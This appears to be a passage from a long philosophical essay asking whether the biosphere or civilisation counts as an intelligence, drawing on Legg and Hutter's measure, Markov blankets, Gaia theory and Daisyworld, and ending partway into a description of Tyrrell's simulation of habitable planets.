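These accounts are partly rivals, but together they suggest four tests for whether an outcome is a goal.

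| Test | What to look for | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after disturbance | The system gets back on course when something pushes it off | Rosenblueth and colleagues, Nagel, McShea |
| Varied routes to the outcome | It succeeds from different starting points and by different kinds of action | Nagel and McShea on starting points, Bennett on kinds of action |
| Better prediction than mechanism alone gives | The goal predicts things that a workable account of the mechanism does not | Dennett, Bennett, Orseau and colleagues |
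| Evidence that favours this goal over rival ones | The behaviour fits this goal where other goals would lead to something else | Bennett, MacDermott and colleagues |

Bennett's example for the last test is a monkey that gives a warning cry. It may want its companions to believe a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To tell which, we need cases where a cry serves one goal but not the other, such as when it alerts the others to the leopard but climbing would be no use. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changing a system's circumstances may separate its true goals from ones that just happened to fit its behaviour, though they leave this to future work.

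A thermostat passes the first test. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs longer and the room warms up again. It does badly on varied routes, since it can only flip a switch. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts hardly anything beyond the rule that the switch closes when the sensor is cold. A warm lamp beside the sensor will keep the boiler off while the room gets colder, which is evidence that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor and not of the room. Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case, and notes that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

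Rivers do well on the first two tests but fail the third and fourth, so reaching the sea is a tendency of many rivers but not a goal. If a landslide blocks a river, the water rises until it spills over or flows round it. Rivers also reach the sea from many different sources and along very different courses, though always by the same means. But the rule that water runs downhill predicts all of this, and it also predicts cases that a goal of reaching the sea would not, such as the Okavango, which flows away from the coast and ends in the Kalahari.

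A cat hunting a mouse passes the first three tests easily. If we block its path, it goes around, and it may stalk, pounce or wait for an hour beside a hole. If the mouse moves to another room, we can predict that the cat will follow, even if we don't know which muscles it will use. No usable description of its nerves and muscles would tell us as much.

The fourth test is harder to apply, because the cat might be after a meal or just the hunt. Feeding it first would help to distinguish these goals. Cats often go on hunting when they are full, which is evidence against food as the only goal. Such evidence can rule out some goals and still leave more than one, since the cat might want this mouse in particular or any small moving thing.

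Failing the tests is also weaker evidence against a goal than passing them is for one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can mislead, because circumstances may prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could. For example, a cat shut in a carrier can't catch mice even if it wants to.

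## Whether an intelligence needs a boundary

A cat has a skin, so we can easily say what reaches it from outside and what it does in response. The boundary of the biosphere or civilisation is much less clear. Whether this matters depends on what intelligence is, and the best-known formal definition assumes that an agent is separate from its environment.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. They drew on experts' definitions of human intelligence and defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

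In their mathematical version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. This goal can cover many different tasks, because each environment has its own rules for what earns a reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

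They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The measure combines an agent's results in every environment:

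Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

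Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits and chess with a complexity of 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. (Real environments would need far longer descriptions.) A chess specialist that expects a reward of 1 at chess and 0 in the guessing game scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A mediocre all-rounder that expects 0.5 in the guessing game and 0.2 at chess scores 0.125 + 0.006, or about 0.13. The all-rounder is therefore about four times as intelligent on this measure, despite being much worse at chess.

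This result depends on the weights. If both environments counted equally, the specialist would score higher, averaging 0.5 to the all-rounder's 0.35. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. In practice, we can also only approximate the score, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

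### The argument for bounded agents

The definition supports an argument that the biosphere is not an intelligence. If intelligence is success across many environments, an intelligent system needs inputs and actions that are distinct from its environment. But the biosphere makes much of its own environment, and it has had only one history. So we should keep the word "intelligence" for bounded agents, which the biosphere is not.

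Each step is open to question, starting with the requirement for many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very simple learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked. Kasparov, by contrast, would still have been a strong player if someone had changed the rules. But Deep Blue still scores above zero, so on their measure a lack of breadth makes a system less intelligent without disqualifying it.

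Other definitions require less breadth. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, begin with one they attribute to the psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". A flatworm regrowing a lost head has a single goal, but it can reach that goal in surprising conditions. Barium destroys flatworms' heads, but the worms then grow new ones that work despite the barium. They do this by changing the activity of a handful of their tens of thousands of genes, although nothing in their history had prepared them for barium. Newts are similarly flexible in making kidney tubules, whose walls are normally formed by eight to ten cells. When researchers made the cells abnormally large, fewer cells formed the wall, and in the extreme case a single cell bent round on itself to leave the right hole in the middle.

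These cases come close to Bennett's condition that a goal should unify different kinds of action. They suggest that skill at one task can count as intelligence if the system can do it in several ways. Speed also matters because, as Legg and Hutter point out, a problem may need hardly any intelligence if there is time to try a vast number of solutions. Natural selection has had billions of years to do that, so an ingenious result is weaker evidence of an ingenious biosphere than it might seem.

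The next step in the argument is that a system can succeed only if its inputs and actions are distinct from an environment. Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes the work of Eric Drexler, who argues that AI systems need not be agents and that the most economically important ones are not built as agents. Flint's face-recognition program, for example, provides an intelligent service without having a goal. But it still takes in a photograph and returns an answer, so we can tell it apart from its surroundings. Drexler's services are therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't need a goal, but not that it can do without a boundary.

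Flint's own optimising systems are a better challenge, because the definition treats each as a whole with nothing outside it to act on. In one example, builders live in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back, and the chamber as a whole moves towards containing a finished house. Building the house plainly takes intelligence, but we can find that intelligence in the builders, each of whom is a bounded agent. If we replace the builders with a seed, we get another of Flint's examples, a growing tree, which few people would call intelligent. So the examples show that a system can reach a target without a boundary, but not that it can be intelligent without one.

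Requiring a very strict boundary would exclude humans too. Flint also draws on Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on "embedded agency", which starts from the fact that any real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment and obeys the same laws. Its thinking is a physical process, so it can affect the world in ways other than its intended actions, as when a computer calculating a chess move warms the room. A boundary is a reasonable requirement only if it means that we can say well enough what goes into a system and what it does.

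### Does the biosphere have an outside?

The biosphere can meet that looser requirement, though how well depends on where we draw its boundary. If the boundary includes the air and water that organisms use, as it does on the definition adopted here, sunlight and asteroid impacts are inputs from outside, and the outputs include reflected light and waste heat. This makes the biosphere a rather odd agent, because the Sun doesn't react to anything the biosphere does. If the boundary includes only the organisms, the air, sea and rock become their environment, and the organisms and their environment affect each other.

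Organisms have changed that environment enormously, for example by adding oxygen to the air, but it is still an environment, just as a pond is still part of a beaver's environment when beavers built it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, what the environment does next can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The framework would fail to apply only if there were nothing outside the agent.

Some astrobiologists have suggested that the biosphere has a kind of membrane. Oxygen from living things forms the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light, so life maintains a shield that controls what gets in. They also suggest a second candidate, the "cold trap", which is the level of the atmosphere where rising water vapour condenses and falls back as rain. It has helped to stop the oceans from escaping into space, and oxygen partly determines its height. They admit that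 these ideas are highly speculative. Unlike a cell's membrane, which can change what it lets through according to the state of the cell, ozone absorbs ultraviolet light whether or not that is good for anything below.

An example from Legg and Hutter bears on the question of having only one history. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who say yes get the money. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is likely to work, given what the agent knows, and that a single success may be luck.

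Life on Earth has survived once, and we can't rerun its history to see how often it would have survived. This limits our evidence, but life might still have coped with other conditions, just as someone who has never left their village might have coped elsewhere. Its one history also presented many different problems one after another, including a brightening Sun and perhaps several periods when the oceans froze.

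The argument for bounded agents overlooks the reward, which is probably a bigger obstacle. The biosphere receives no signal of how well it is doing, so people who want to score it have to decide what counts as success. Legg and Hutter remark that if the standard were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Civilisation also lacks an agreed reward, but it has a stronger claim to handling a wide range of environments, because people have used tools and institutions to live in deserts, on polar ice and in orbit.

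### Markov blankets

Skins and cell walls are little help in finding the edge of a planet-sized system, so some researchers look for statistical boundaries instead. They most often use the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning behind it with a burglar alarm that responds to movement. If your neighbour's cat gets into the house, the alarm is more likely to go off. But once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat tells you nothing more about the alarm, so the cat and the alarm are statistically independent given the movement.

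A Markov blanket is a set of variables that does this for everything on either side of it:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

If you know the state of the Markov blanket, learning what is happening outside it won't improve your estimate of what is happening inside. *The Markov blankets of life* divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a bacterium swimming towards sugar, the sensory states would be its receptors and the active states would be the movements of its tail.

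This division is central to the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, it holds that anything that keeps itself going will behave as if it were predicting its sensory states and acting to keep the errors small. In *Future climates* (2020), Rubin, Parr and colleagues applied it to the Gaia hypothesis. They treat the biosphere's metabolic rates as the internal states, solar radiation at the Earth's surface as the external state, and changes in global temperature driven by the oceans as the sensory states. The active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and in albedo, the share of sunlight the planet reflects. They conclude that we can describe life's metabolism as inferring what the Sun is doing.

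This is an ingenious way to give the biosphere inputs and actions, but it works only if the Sun affects metabolism solely through the blanket. Sunlight warms plants, but they also use it directly. If brighter light speeds up photosynthesis even when the temperature stays the same, then temperature does not screen off metabolism from the Sun, and the blanket is incomplete.

Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, extend the blanket to the whole biosphere, including rock, soil, water and air. The outside is then space and the planet's molten core, which affect the biosphere through such things as sunlight, tides, volcanoes and meteor impacts. Their examples of the biosphere affecting the outside are less convincing. These include the Earth's gravity, which slightly disturbs the orbits of other planets, and the Earth's magnetic field. But a lifeless Earth would have nearly the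 same gravity, and the magnetic field comes from the core, which the paper places outside the biosphere. Montgomery and Hipólito accept that the biosphere is continuous with the rest of the universe, but defend the blanket as a useful statistical tool, much as we find it useful to distinguish countries from continents.

Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating this tool as a discovery about the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", features of a model that help scientists make inferences, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real physical boundaries of organisms or other systems. The mathematics provides only Pearl blankets, and moving from these to Friston blankets requires a separate argument that the model's variables match real divisions in nature. They list the climate paper among many applications of the free energy principle, alongside work on the boundaries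 of minds and the survival of societies.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to confuse a blanket used as a convenience with one that is a real thing, but they see a continuum between the two. That seems right for a cell, where the statistical boundary and the visible membrane are likely to fall in roughly the same place. The biosphere has no such membrane to check the statistics against, except perhaps the ozone layer, so its blanket belongs near the convenience end.

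Another reply, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), emphasises the difference between watching and intervening. To find out what its own actions cause, a system must represent where it ends and the world begins. The commentary concludes that this places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". People can represent this boundary, and so can a government that publishes separate figures for its own emissions and everyone else's. Apart from animals, nothing in the biosphere is known to do so.

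Even a real Markov blanket would not be enough to make something an agent. According to *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, the free energy principle applies to any system stable enough to be identified more than once, which includes many things nobody calls intelligent. *The Markov blankets of life* therefore distinguishes "mere" active inference, which describes even two pendulums whose swings synchronise, from an adaptive kind, in which a system selects actions for their expected effects on its future. Showing that the biosphere has a blanket would establish at least "mere" active inference, but not whether the biosphere also has the adaptive kind, as organisms do.

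### Individuality as information

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) look for boundaries in time, proposing that an individual is whatever carries information about itself from its past into its future. Their method is meant to be usable on another planet by visitors who don't know what life there looks like, and to recognise an ant colony, a mat of microbes or a cultural system as readily as a cat. On their account, individuality is a matter of degree and individuals can contain other individuals. A person and the firm they work for could therefore both qualify, as could the biosphere and an organism within it.

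They split the world into a system, S, and an environment, E, and ask how well the present predicts the system's next state. Writing I for the information that one thing gives about another, in bits, they define three quantities:

organismal individuality = I(next S; present S)

colonial individuality = I(next S; present S, given present E)

environmental determination = I(next S; present E, given present S)

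A lamp with two equally likely states shows how the three measures differ. If the lamp never changes, its present state fully predicts its next state, so organismal and colonial individuality are both 1 bit and environmental determination is 0. If the lamp instead copies a switch that someone sets at random every minute, all the information about its next state comes from outside, so both kinds of individuality are 0 and environmental determination is 1 bit. In a third case, someone chooses at random each minute whether to press a button that reverses the lamp. Neither the lamp's present state nor the button predicts the next state alone, but together they predict it perfectly, so organismal individuality is 0, while colonial individuality and environmental determination are both 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues associate this last pattern with microbes whose organisation depends on constant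 interaction with their surroundings, and the biosphere might plausibly resemble them.

An untouched lamp is hardly an agent. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a system completely insensitive to its environment is not adaptive in any real sense. Their measures are meant to detect whether something persists as a unit, which is only part of what an intelligence needs.

Organismal and colonial individuality are hard to use for finding the biosphere's edge because they never fall when we make the system bigger. If we start with the forests and add the soil, the oceans and then the crust, each score either rises or stays the same. Krakauer and colleagues admit that the two measures cannot locate precise boundaries without some penalty for size, but they do not propose a specific one. The number of candidate boundaries is also enormous. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains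 that n variables can form a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. Ten variables give 1,022 splits, and thirty give more than a billion.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding any other species would make the prediction worse. This gives the search a stopping point. But the study tracks only the populations of species, and treats species outside the group as the environment. Its method would need extending to air, water and rock before we could use it to test whether life and its surroundings form one individual.

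### The size of a system's goals

The biologist Michael Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the boundary of what a system can care about or control. The name comes from physics, where a light cone is the region of space and time that a flash of light can reach. Pezzulo and Levin describe the cognitive version as the size of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar concentration nearby. A person can store sugar to bake a cake next week, or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, beyond their own lifetime. A group of amphibian cells can rebuild a missing limb, a goal far bigger than any one cell could represent.

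The cone has more than two dimensions, and a system may do well on some and badly on others. A honey bee can navigate over long distances but probably doesn't plan far ahead. Civilisation's cone would be very large if we counted everything its members work towards, since people have signed treaties to protect the whole planet's ozone layer for generations to come. But those goals may belong only to the people and group agents within civilisation, and not to civilisation itself.

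The size of the biosphere's cone depends on whether habitability is a goal. If it is, the biosphere has been pursuing a planet-wide goal for billions of years, and its cone is far larger than any person's. If habitability is only a tendency, the biosphere may have no cone beyond those of its organisms. The idea of a cone is useful for describing an agent we have already found, but we can't use it to settle which is true, because we have to identify a system's goals before we can measure them.

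Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, proposes looking for an intelligence by testing which way of influencing a system works best, a property he calls persuadability. Making a clock run differently requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to rewards and a person may respond to reasons. If treating a system as having goals gives better control over it than rebuilding its mechanism does, that is evidence that it belongs further along this scale. The test resembles Dennett's standard of useful prediction but also requires successful intervention.

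So far, people have changed the biosphere by physical means such as burning fuel and clearing forests. Nobody has found a way to change its behaviour by giving it a new setting, let alone by reasoning with it. Civilisation looks easier to persuade because laws, prices and arguments change what it does, though they seem to work by changing what individual people and organisations do.

Levin holds that there is no sharp line between real cognition and behaviour that only looks like it, since every human being develops gradually from an egg cell. He suggests dropping the quotation marks when we say that a simple system "knows" something. Development is gradual, but that doesn't show that the two ends of the scale are alike, just as we can tell noon from midnight even though dusk has no exact beginning.

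### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel and colleagues argue that this sort of choice is unavoidable. They start with four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't judge any of the four without first choosing a reference frame, and that more than one is usually available.

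In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that someone is holding may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Many things in civilisation can also be classified either way. We can count a power station, for instance, as part of civilisation or as part of the environment in which people make decisions.

The source of an action is no easier to identify. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could call falling over the wall's action, but its source is outside the wall. In less obvious cases, whether we identify a source can depend on which variables we include in a causal model. Whether a system is adaptive can also depend on how we describe it. If it always gives the same response to the same input, we can call it adaptive because its output varies with its input, or fixed because its rule stays the same. Plankton that multiply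 whenever iron reaches them fit either description.

The dispute is partly about facts, because choosing a frame doesn't fix the answer, just as choosing predictive power as the standard for goals didn't. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and we can measure both. Similarly, two people who agree to draw the boundary round the Earth's organisms and to treat steady temperature as the possible goal can still disagree about how the planet behaves, such as whether the organisms would counteract a brightening Sun.

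The dispute is only about the word "intelligent" when both sides agree on everything the system does and would do, but disagree on whether to call it intelligent. Lovelock's claim that Gaia is intelligent in the way a thermostat is comes close to this, because a critic who accepts that the biosphere regulates its temperature can object to little besides the word.

Abel and colleagues argue their case philosophically and leave a formal proof for later. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency. If it doesn't, we could agree on a frame and find that the biosphere isn't an agent without settling whether it is intelligent.

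### What each definition costs

Legg and Hutter's definition makes "intelligent" an informative word and lets us compare a dog with a computer program. But we must choose a boundary and a reward before we can apply it, and people can reasonably dispute both choices for the biosphere. A system that does one difficult thing in many clever ways, as a regenerating flatworm does, also scores low under this definition.

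If we require less breadth, the flatworm counts as intelligent, but we then have to exclude the oven some other way. We could do that by requiring a system to reach its target by varied means. If we also drop the boundary and count every system that reliably reaches a target, we include the rain and rock that steady the climate. The biosphere would then almost certainly qualify, but we would have learned very little about it. With Levin's sliding scale, we don't have to exclude anything, but we have to say how intelligent the biosphere is, and at what, instead of answering yes or no.

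It seems best to require an intelligence to have a boundary, but only a loose one. This standard is no stricter for a planet than for a person, and anyone who calls something an intelligence must then say what is inside it, what is outside and what passes between them. The living part of the biosphere meets this condition, with the Earth's organisms on one side and the air, sea and rock on the other. Civilisation can meet it too, provided we say which machines and fields belong to it. The argument that agents need boundaries therefore rules out neither of them, though having a boundary is far from enough to make them intelligent. For the biosphere, a good deal also depends on whether organisms act on their surroundings in ways that keep the planet habitable.

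## Whether the biosphere regulates itself

The name "Gaia" covers claims of very different strength, which Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) arrange on a spectrum in *Gaia as Solaris*. At the weak end, Gaia means little more than that organisms depend on one another and on their surroundings. At the strong end is the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which steadies its planet's orbit around two suns and may have a mind.

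Most of the scientific argument concerns two claims between these extremes. Weak Gaia is the claim that life affects the planet, and strong Gaia is the claim that life keeps it habitable through feedbacks that oppose harmful changes.

Nobody seriously disputes weak Gaia. Oxygen became a major part of the air only after photosynthesis spread, and *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) points out that volcanoes now exchange far less gas with the air than living things do. But a large effect can be harmful, so this evidence does little to support strong Gaia.

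The simulated Earth that stayed habitable without life is some evidence against strong Gaia. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* reports that the simulation also matched 19 measured properties of the planet before industry, from the carbon dioxide in the air to the size of the inner core. The comparison did not include conditions on the early Earth, when the Sun was dimmest. Even if the Earth could have stayed habitable without life, life may still have helped keep it habitable.

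### Daisyworld

Early critics objected that organisms would need foresight to regulate a planet. In 1983 Lovelock and his colleague Andrew Watson replied with Daisyworld, a computer model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and cool them. The area that each colour covers changes according to two equations:

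change in area = area × (bare ground × growth rate − 0.3)

growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)²

Areas are fractions of the planet's surface, and 0.3 is the death rate. Daisies grow fastest at 22.5 degrees Celsius and stop growing at about 5 and 40 degrees. Three more equations connect the daisies to the climate:

A = 0.75 × white area + 0.25 × black area + 0.5 × bare ground

σ(T + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

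local temperature = T + 20 × (A − local albedo)

A is the planet's albedo, T is its average temperature, L is the brightness of its sun compared with a standard value, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. The second equation sets the heat the planet radiates equal to the heat it absorbs.

With L at 1, a bare planet would settle at 27 degrees. If both colours of daisy hold steady there, each grows exactly as fast as it dies, so both must have the same growth rate. A black patch is always 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees warmer than a white one, so the two must lie 5 degrees either side of the ideal, black at 27.5 degrees and white at 17.5. The growth rate at both temperatures is 0.918, which balances the deaths when 0.3/0.918, or about 33 per cent, of the ground is bare. The remaining equations give 40 per cent white daisies, 27 per cent black daisies and an average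 temperature of about 22 degrees.

Now suppose the sun becomes 20 per cent brighter. A bare planet would heat up from 27 degrees to 41. On a planet with daisies, the white daisies spread to 58 per cent of the surface, the black daisies shrink to 10 per cent, and the average temperature settles at about 20 degrees. The planet ends up slightly cooler than it was under the dimmer sun, even though each daisy only grows where the temperature suits it.

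This answers the objection about foresight, but Daisyworld makes regulation unusually easy. A white daisy on a hot planet cools itself as well as the planet, so it benefits directly from its effect on the climate. Lenton and colleagues call this a special case. Many real organisms affect the climate through gases that mix across the whole atmosphere and last far longer than the organisms do, so an individual gains nothing from releasing a helpful one. Daisyworld also starts with two suitable kinds of daisy and leaves out how a planet would come to have them.

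The model also assumes that daisies can't evolve to prefer a different temperature. In a related model of microbes in a flask, which Lenton and colleagues describe, microbes could adapt to any conditions. "Rebel" microbes sometimes appeared that grew fast on a neglected food and pushed conditions in the flask away from those that suited the rest. The population then crashed, and occasionally everything in the flask died.

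### One planet and no offspring

Biologists usually explain useful traits by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. Over many generations this can turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye. But there is only one Earth, and it has no offspring. The biologists Richard Dawkins and W. Ford Doolittle argued in the early 1980s that natural selection therefore could not have built a planet that regulates itself.

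Doolittle recalls that Lovelock's book "both delighted and infuriated me". The *New York Review of Books* rejected Doolittle's hostile review, but Margulis later helped get it published in another magazine.

The second part of the objection is that selection within a population should favour cheats. If a microbe spends energy on keeping the planet cool, its neighbours enjoy the same climate without that effort and can put their energy into reproducing. Janković and colleagues consider this a strong argument but suggest that the chance to cheat may not last. The ancestors of mitochondria, for instance, were independent bacteria that became permanent parts of larger cells, and nobody thinks that today's bacteria descend from mitochondria that left. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cells with mitochondria reproduced and competed with other cells, whereas the Earth has done neither.

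The objection shows that the Earth's regulation did not evolve through competition among planets, but the Earth might regulate itself anyway. The weathering of rock by rain acts as a thermostat, though natural selection did not produce it. Living things might also stabilise the climate by accident, if the waste they release happens to counteract changes in it. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia – The Earth is an Organism (Not a Darwinian Individual)*, argue that the objection is misdirected, because the Earth could be an organism without being the sort of individual that evolves by natural selection. That may be right, but we would still need another explanation of how the organism came to work.

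### Selection without reproduction

Doolittle later looked for such an explanation. *Darwinizing Gaia* still holds that Gaia does not reproduce, but argues that the hypothesis could make sense to Darwinians if they counted differences in persistence as well as reproduction. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* applies this to the living part of Gaia, treating it as a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade can last for a long or a short time even though it has no offspring.

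The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard had already argued for persistence as a measure of evolutionary success, using examples such as Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah. All its trunks grow from one root system, so it is a single plant that covers about 40 hectares and has lived for thousands of years. It changes shape as trunks die in poor places and new ones survive in better places, without needing to produce a second grove.

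Persistence-based selection takes two main forms. In selection by survival, many things exist at once and the fragile ones disappear. If a thousand planets start with life, the ones that still have it after a billion years will tend to be those with stabilising feedbacks. Sequential selection needs only one planet, which passes through a series of arrangements and spends most of its time in those that last. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, suggest that sequential selection may therefore apply more directly to Gaia.

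Lenton and colleagues trace the idea to the homeostat, a machine that the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby made from four wartime bomb navigation devices. It had to keep four variables within set ranges. Whenever one strayed, the machine kept rewiring itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement.

On a planet, the evolution of new kinds of organism replaces the rewiring. Suppose a microbe evolves that releases a new gas, which makes conditions worse and goes unchecked. Many species die out, perhaps including the microbe itself, and the survivors form a different community. If that community is also unstable, the process repeats. Once a community happens to keep its surroundings steady, it lasts until another new kind of organism or an outside shock upsets it. An observer arriving at a random time will therefore probably find the planet in a stable period.

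This process is much less powerful than natural selection. Lenton and colleagues accept that it can find good-enough arrangements but can't refine them. It can also fail completely. In one simulation they describe, communities typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before a new species set off a global extinction. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) gives a more hopeful account, in which a planet may have a kind of memory. If a harmful innovation dies out but most of the older organisms survive, the next attempt starts with those survivors, and stabilising features can build up. Lenton and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this memory the Earth has.

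A system can also last a long time without being good for life. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, modelled an ocean where four species of microbe recycle a nutrient by two overlapping routes. By-products from one route could alter the climate enough to suppress a species that the other route needed. When this happened, the first route took over, although the genes behind it had no direct advantage over those behind the other route. The ocean then held less of the nutrient on average. But when the climate responded half as fast relative to the microbes, neither route displaced the other.

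Boyle and colleagues conclude that selection between cycles makes sense in theory, but concede that ordinary natural selection will often favour organisms that destabilise the planet. A simpler explanation than their model is that nutrient cycles exist just because organisms release waste that other organisms can use, and nobody has yet shown that this is insufficient to explain real cycles.

### Arthur's cumulative selection

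In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) tries to show that a single thing can acquire complex adaptations without reproducing. Arthur starts with an example from Dawkins, the critic of Gaia. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. We could spin all the wheels on every try, or spin only those that don't yet show the right letter.

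Arthur works out how many turns each method takes on average:

random guessing: T = bᴸ

cumulative, with the letters found in a fixed order: T = L/p − (L − 1)

cumulative, with the letters found in any order: T ≈ (ln L + 0.577)/p

Here b is the number of letters in the alphabet (26 for the lock), L is the length of the phrase (23), and p is the chance that one turn corrects a given wrong wheel (1/26). At one guess a second, random guessing takes 26²³ seconds, or about 10²⁵ years. The cumulative method takes 23 × 26 − 22 = 576 seconds, just under 10 minutes, if we must find the letters from left to right, and about 97 seconds if we can find them in any order.

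There is one lock throughout, and it never reproduces. Arthur concludes that cumulative selection will occur in anything that meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary at random over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. It doesn't vary so fast that it loses its gains before it can build on them.

Arthur calls the limit in the third condition the error threshold. If the letters can come in any order, the formula puts this threshold at about one repeat spin of each correct wheel every 550 turns. Above that rate, the search is effectively random.

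Natural selection is a special case of this general process. In a population of finches, beaks vary, a population with mostly well-suited beaks tends to stay that way, and heredity prevents each generation from starting afresh. Pando, an aspen grove, also meets the conditions, because new trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, so the grove can build on a good patch of soil. Arthur includes the training of neural networks too, but hesitates to call the general process learning, because people don't learn French by trying random utterances on French speakers until one gets a reply.

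Arthur returns to Daisyworld to show that Gaia qualifies, and treats the planet's albedo as the feature under selection. On Daisyworld, at least, albedo meets all three conditions. It varies as daisies are born and die. On a hot planet, a pale surface lasts longer than a dark one because the heat kills dark daisies. And daisies reproduce slowly enough for the albedo to change gradually.

This result is weaker than it appears, because it doesn't show that a planet can assemble a complicated system of regulation piece by piece. Cumulative selection beats guessing by such a huge margin only when many separate parts have to be right, as with the 23 wheels. Daisyworld's albedo is a single number, and the growth equations already explain how it settles. Arthur accepts that the two descriptions are compatible and that neither replaces the other.

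The real Earth clearly meets the first condition, since organisms keep evolving and changing their surroundings. It probably meets the second, because some arrangements last a very long time. Arthur notes that the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that run it have changed. The third is doubtful, because we don't know how many features the Earth's regulation depends on or how often the planet loses one. We therefore can't say whether the Earth is below the error threshold.

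Even if the Earth meets all three conditions, the process favours whatever lasts, and a planet covered in ice can last for millions of years. Arthur makes a milder version of the point with a Daisyworld that has only black daisies. They heat the planet past their own ideal temperature until it is almost too hot for them to grow, and it stays there. Applying the conditions also means assuming that the thing under selection survives every wrong guess, as a lock does, but a single one might kill a biosphere.

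Other critics object to leaving out reproduction. In 2025 the philosophers Mingjun Zhang and Xingyi Li defended the importance of reproduction that forms lineages, and Arthur cites their paper as a criticism of the whole persistence-based programme. There is good reason to think lineages matter. A successful bacterium may have a billion descendants, any of which can produce the next improvement, whereas a successful planet is still only one planet. Arthur's formulas partly answer this objection, because in them extra copies speed up a search much less than keeping past gains does. A billion people making a billion random guesses each would find only about 12 letters of the phrase. Arthur is also happy to let biologists reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce, so this part of the dispute is partly about words.

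### How much was luck?

Perhaps the Earth has just been lucky. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, tested this with 100,000 simulated planets whose temperatures followed one equation:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

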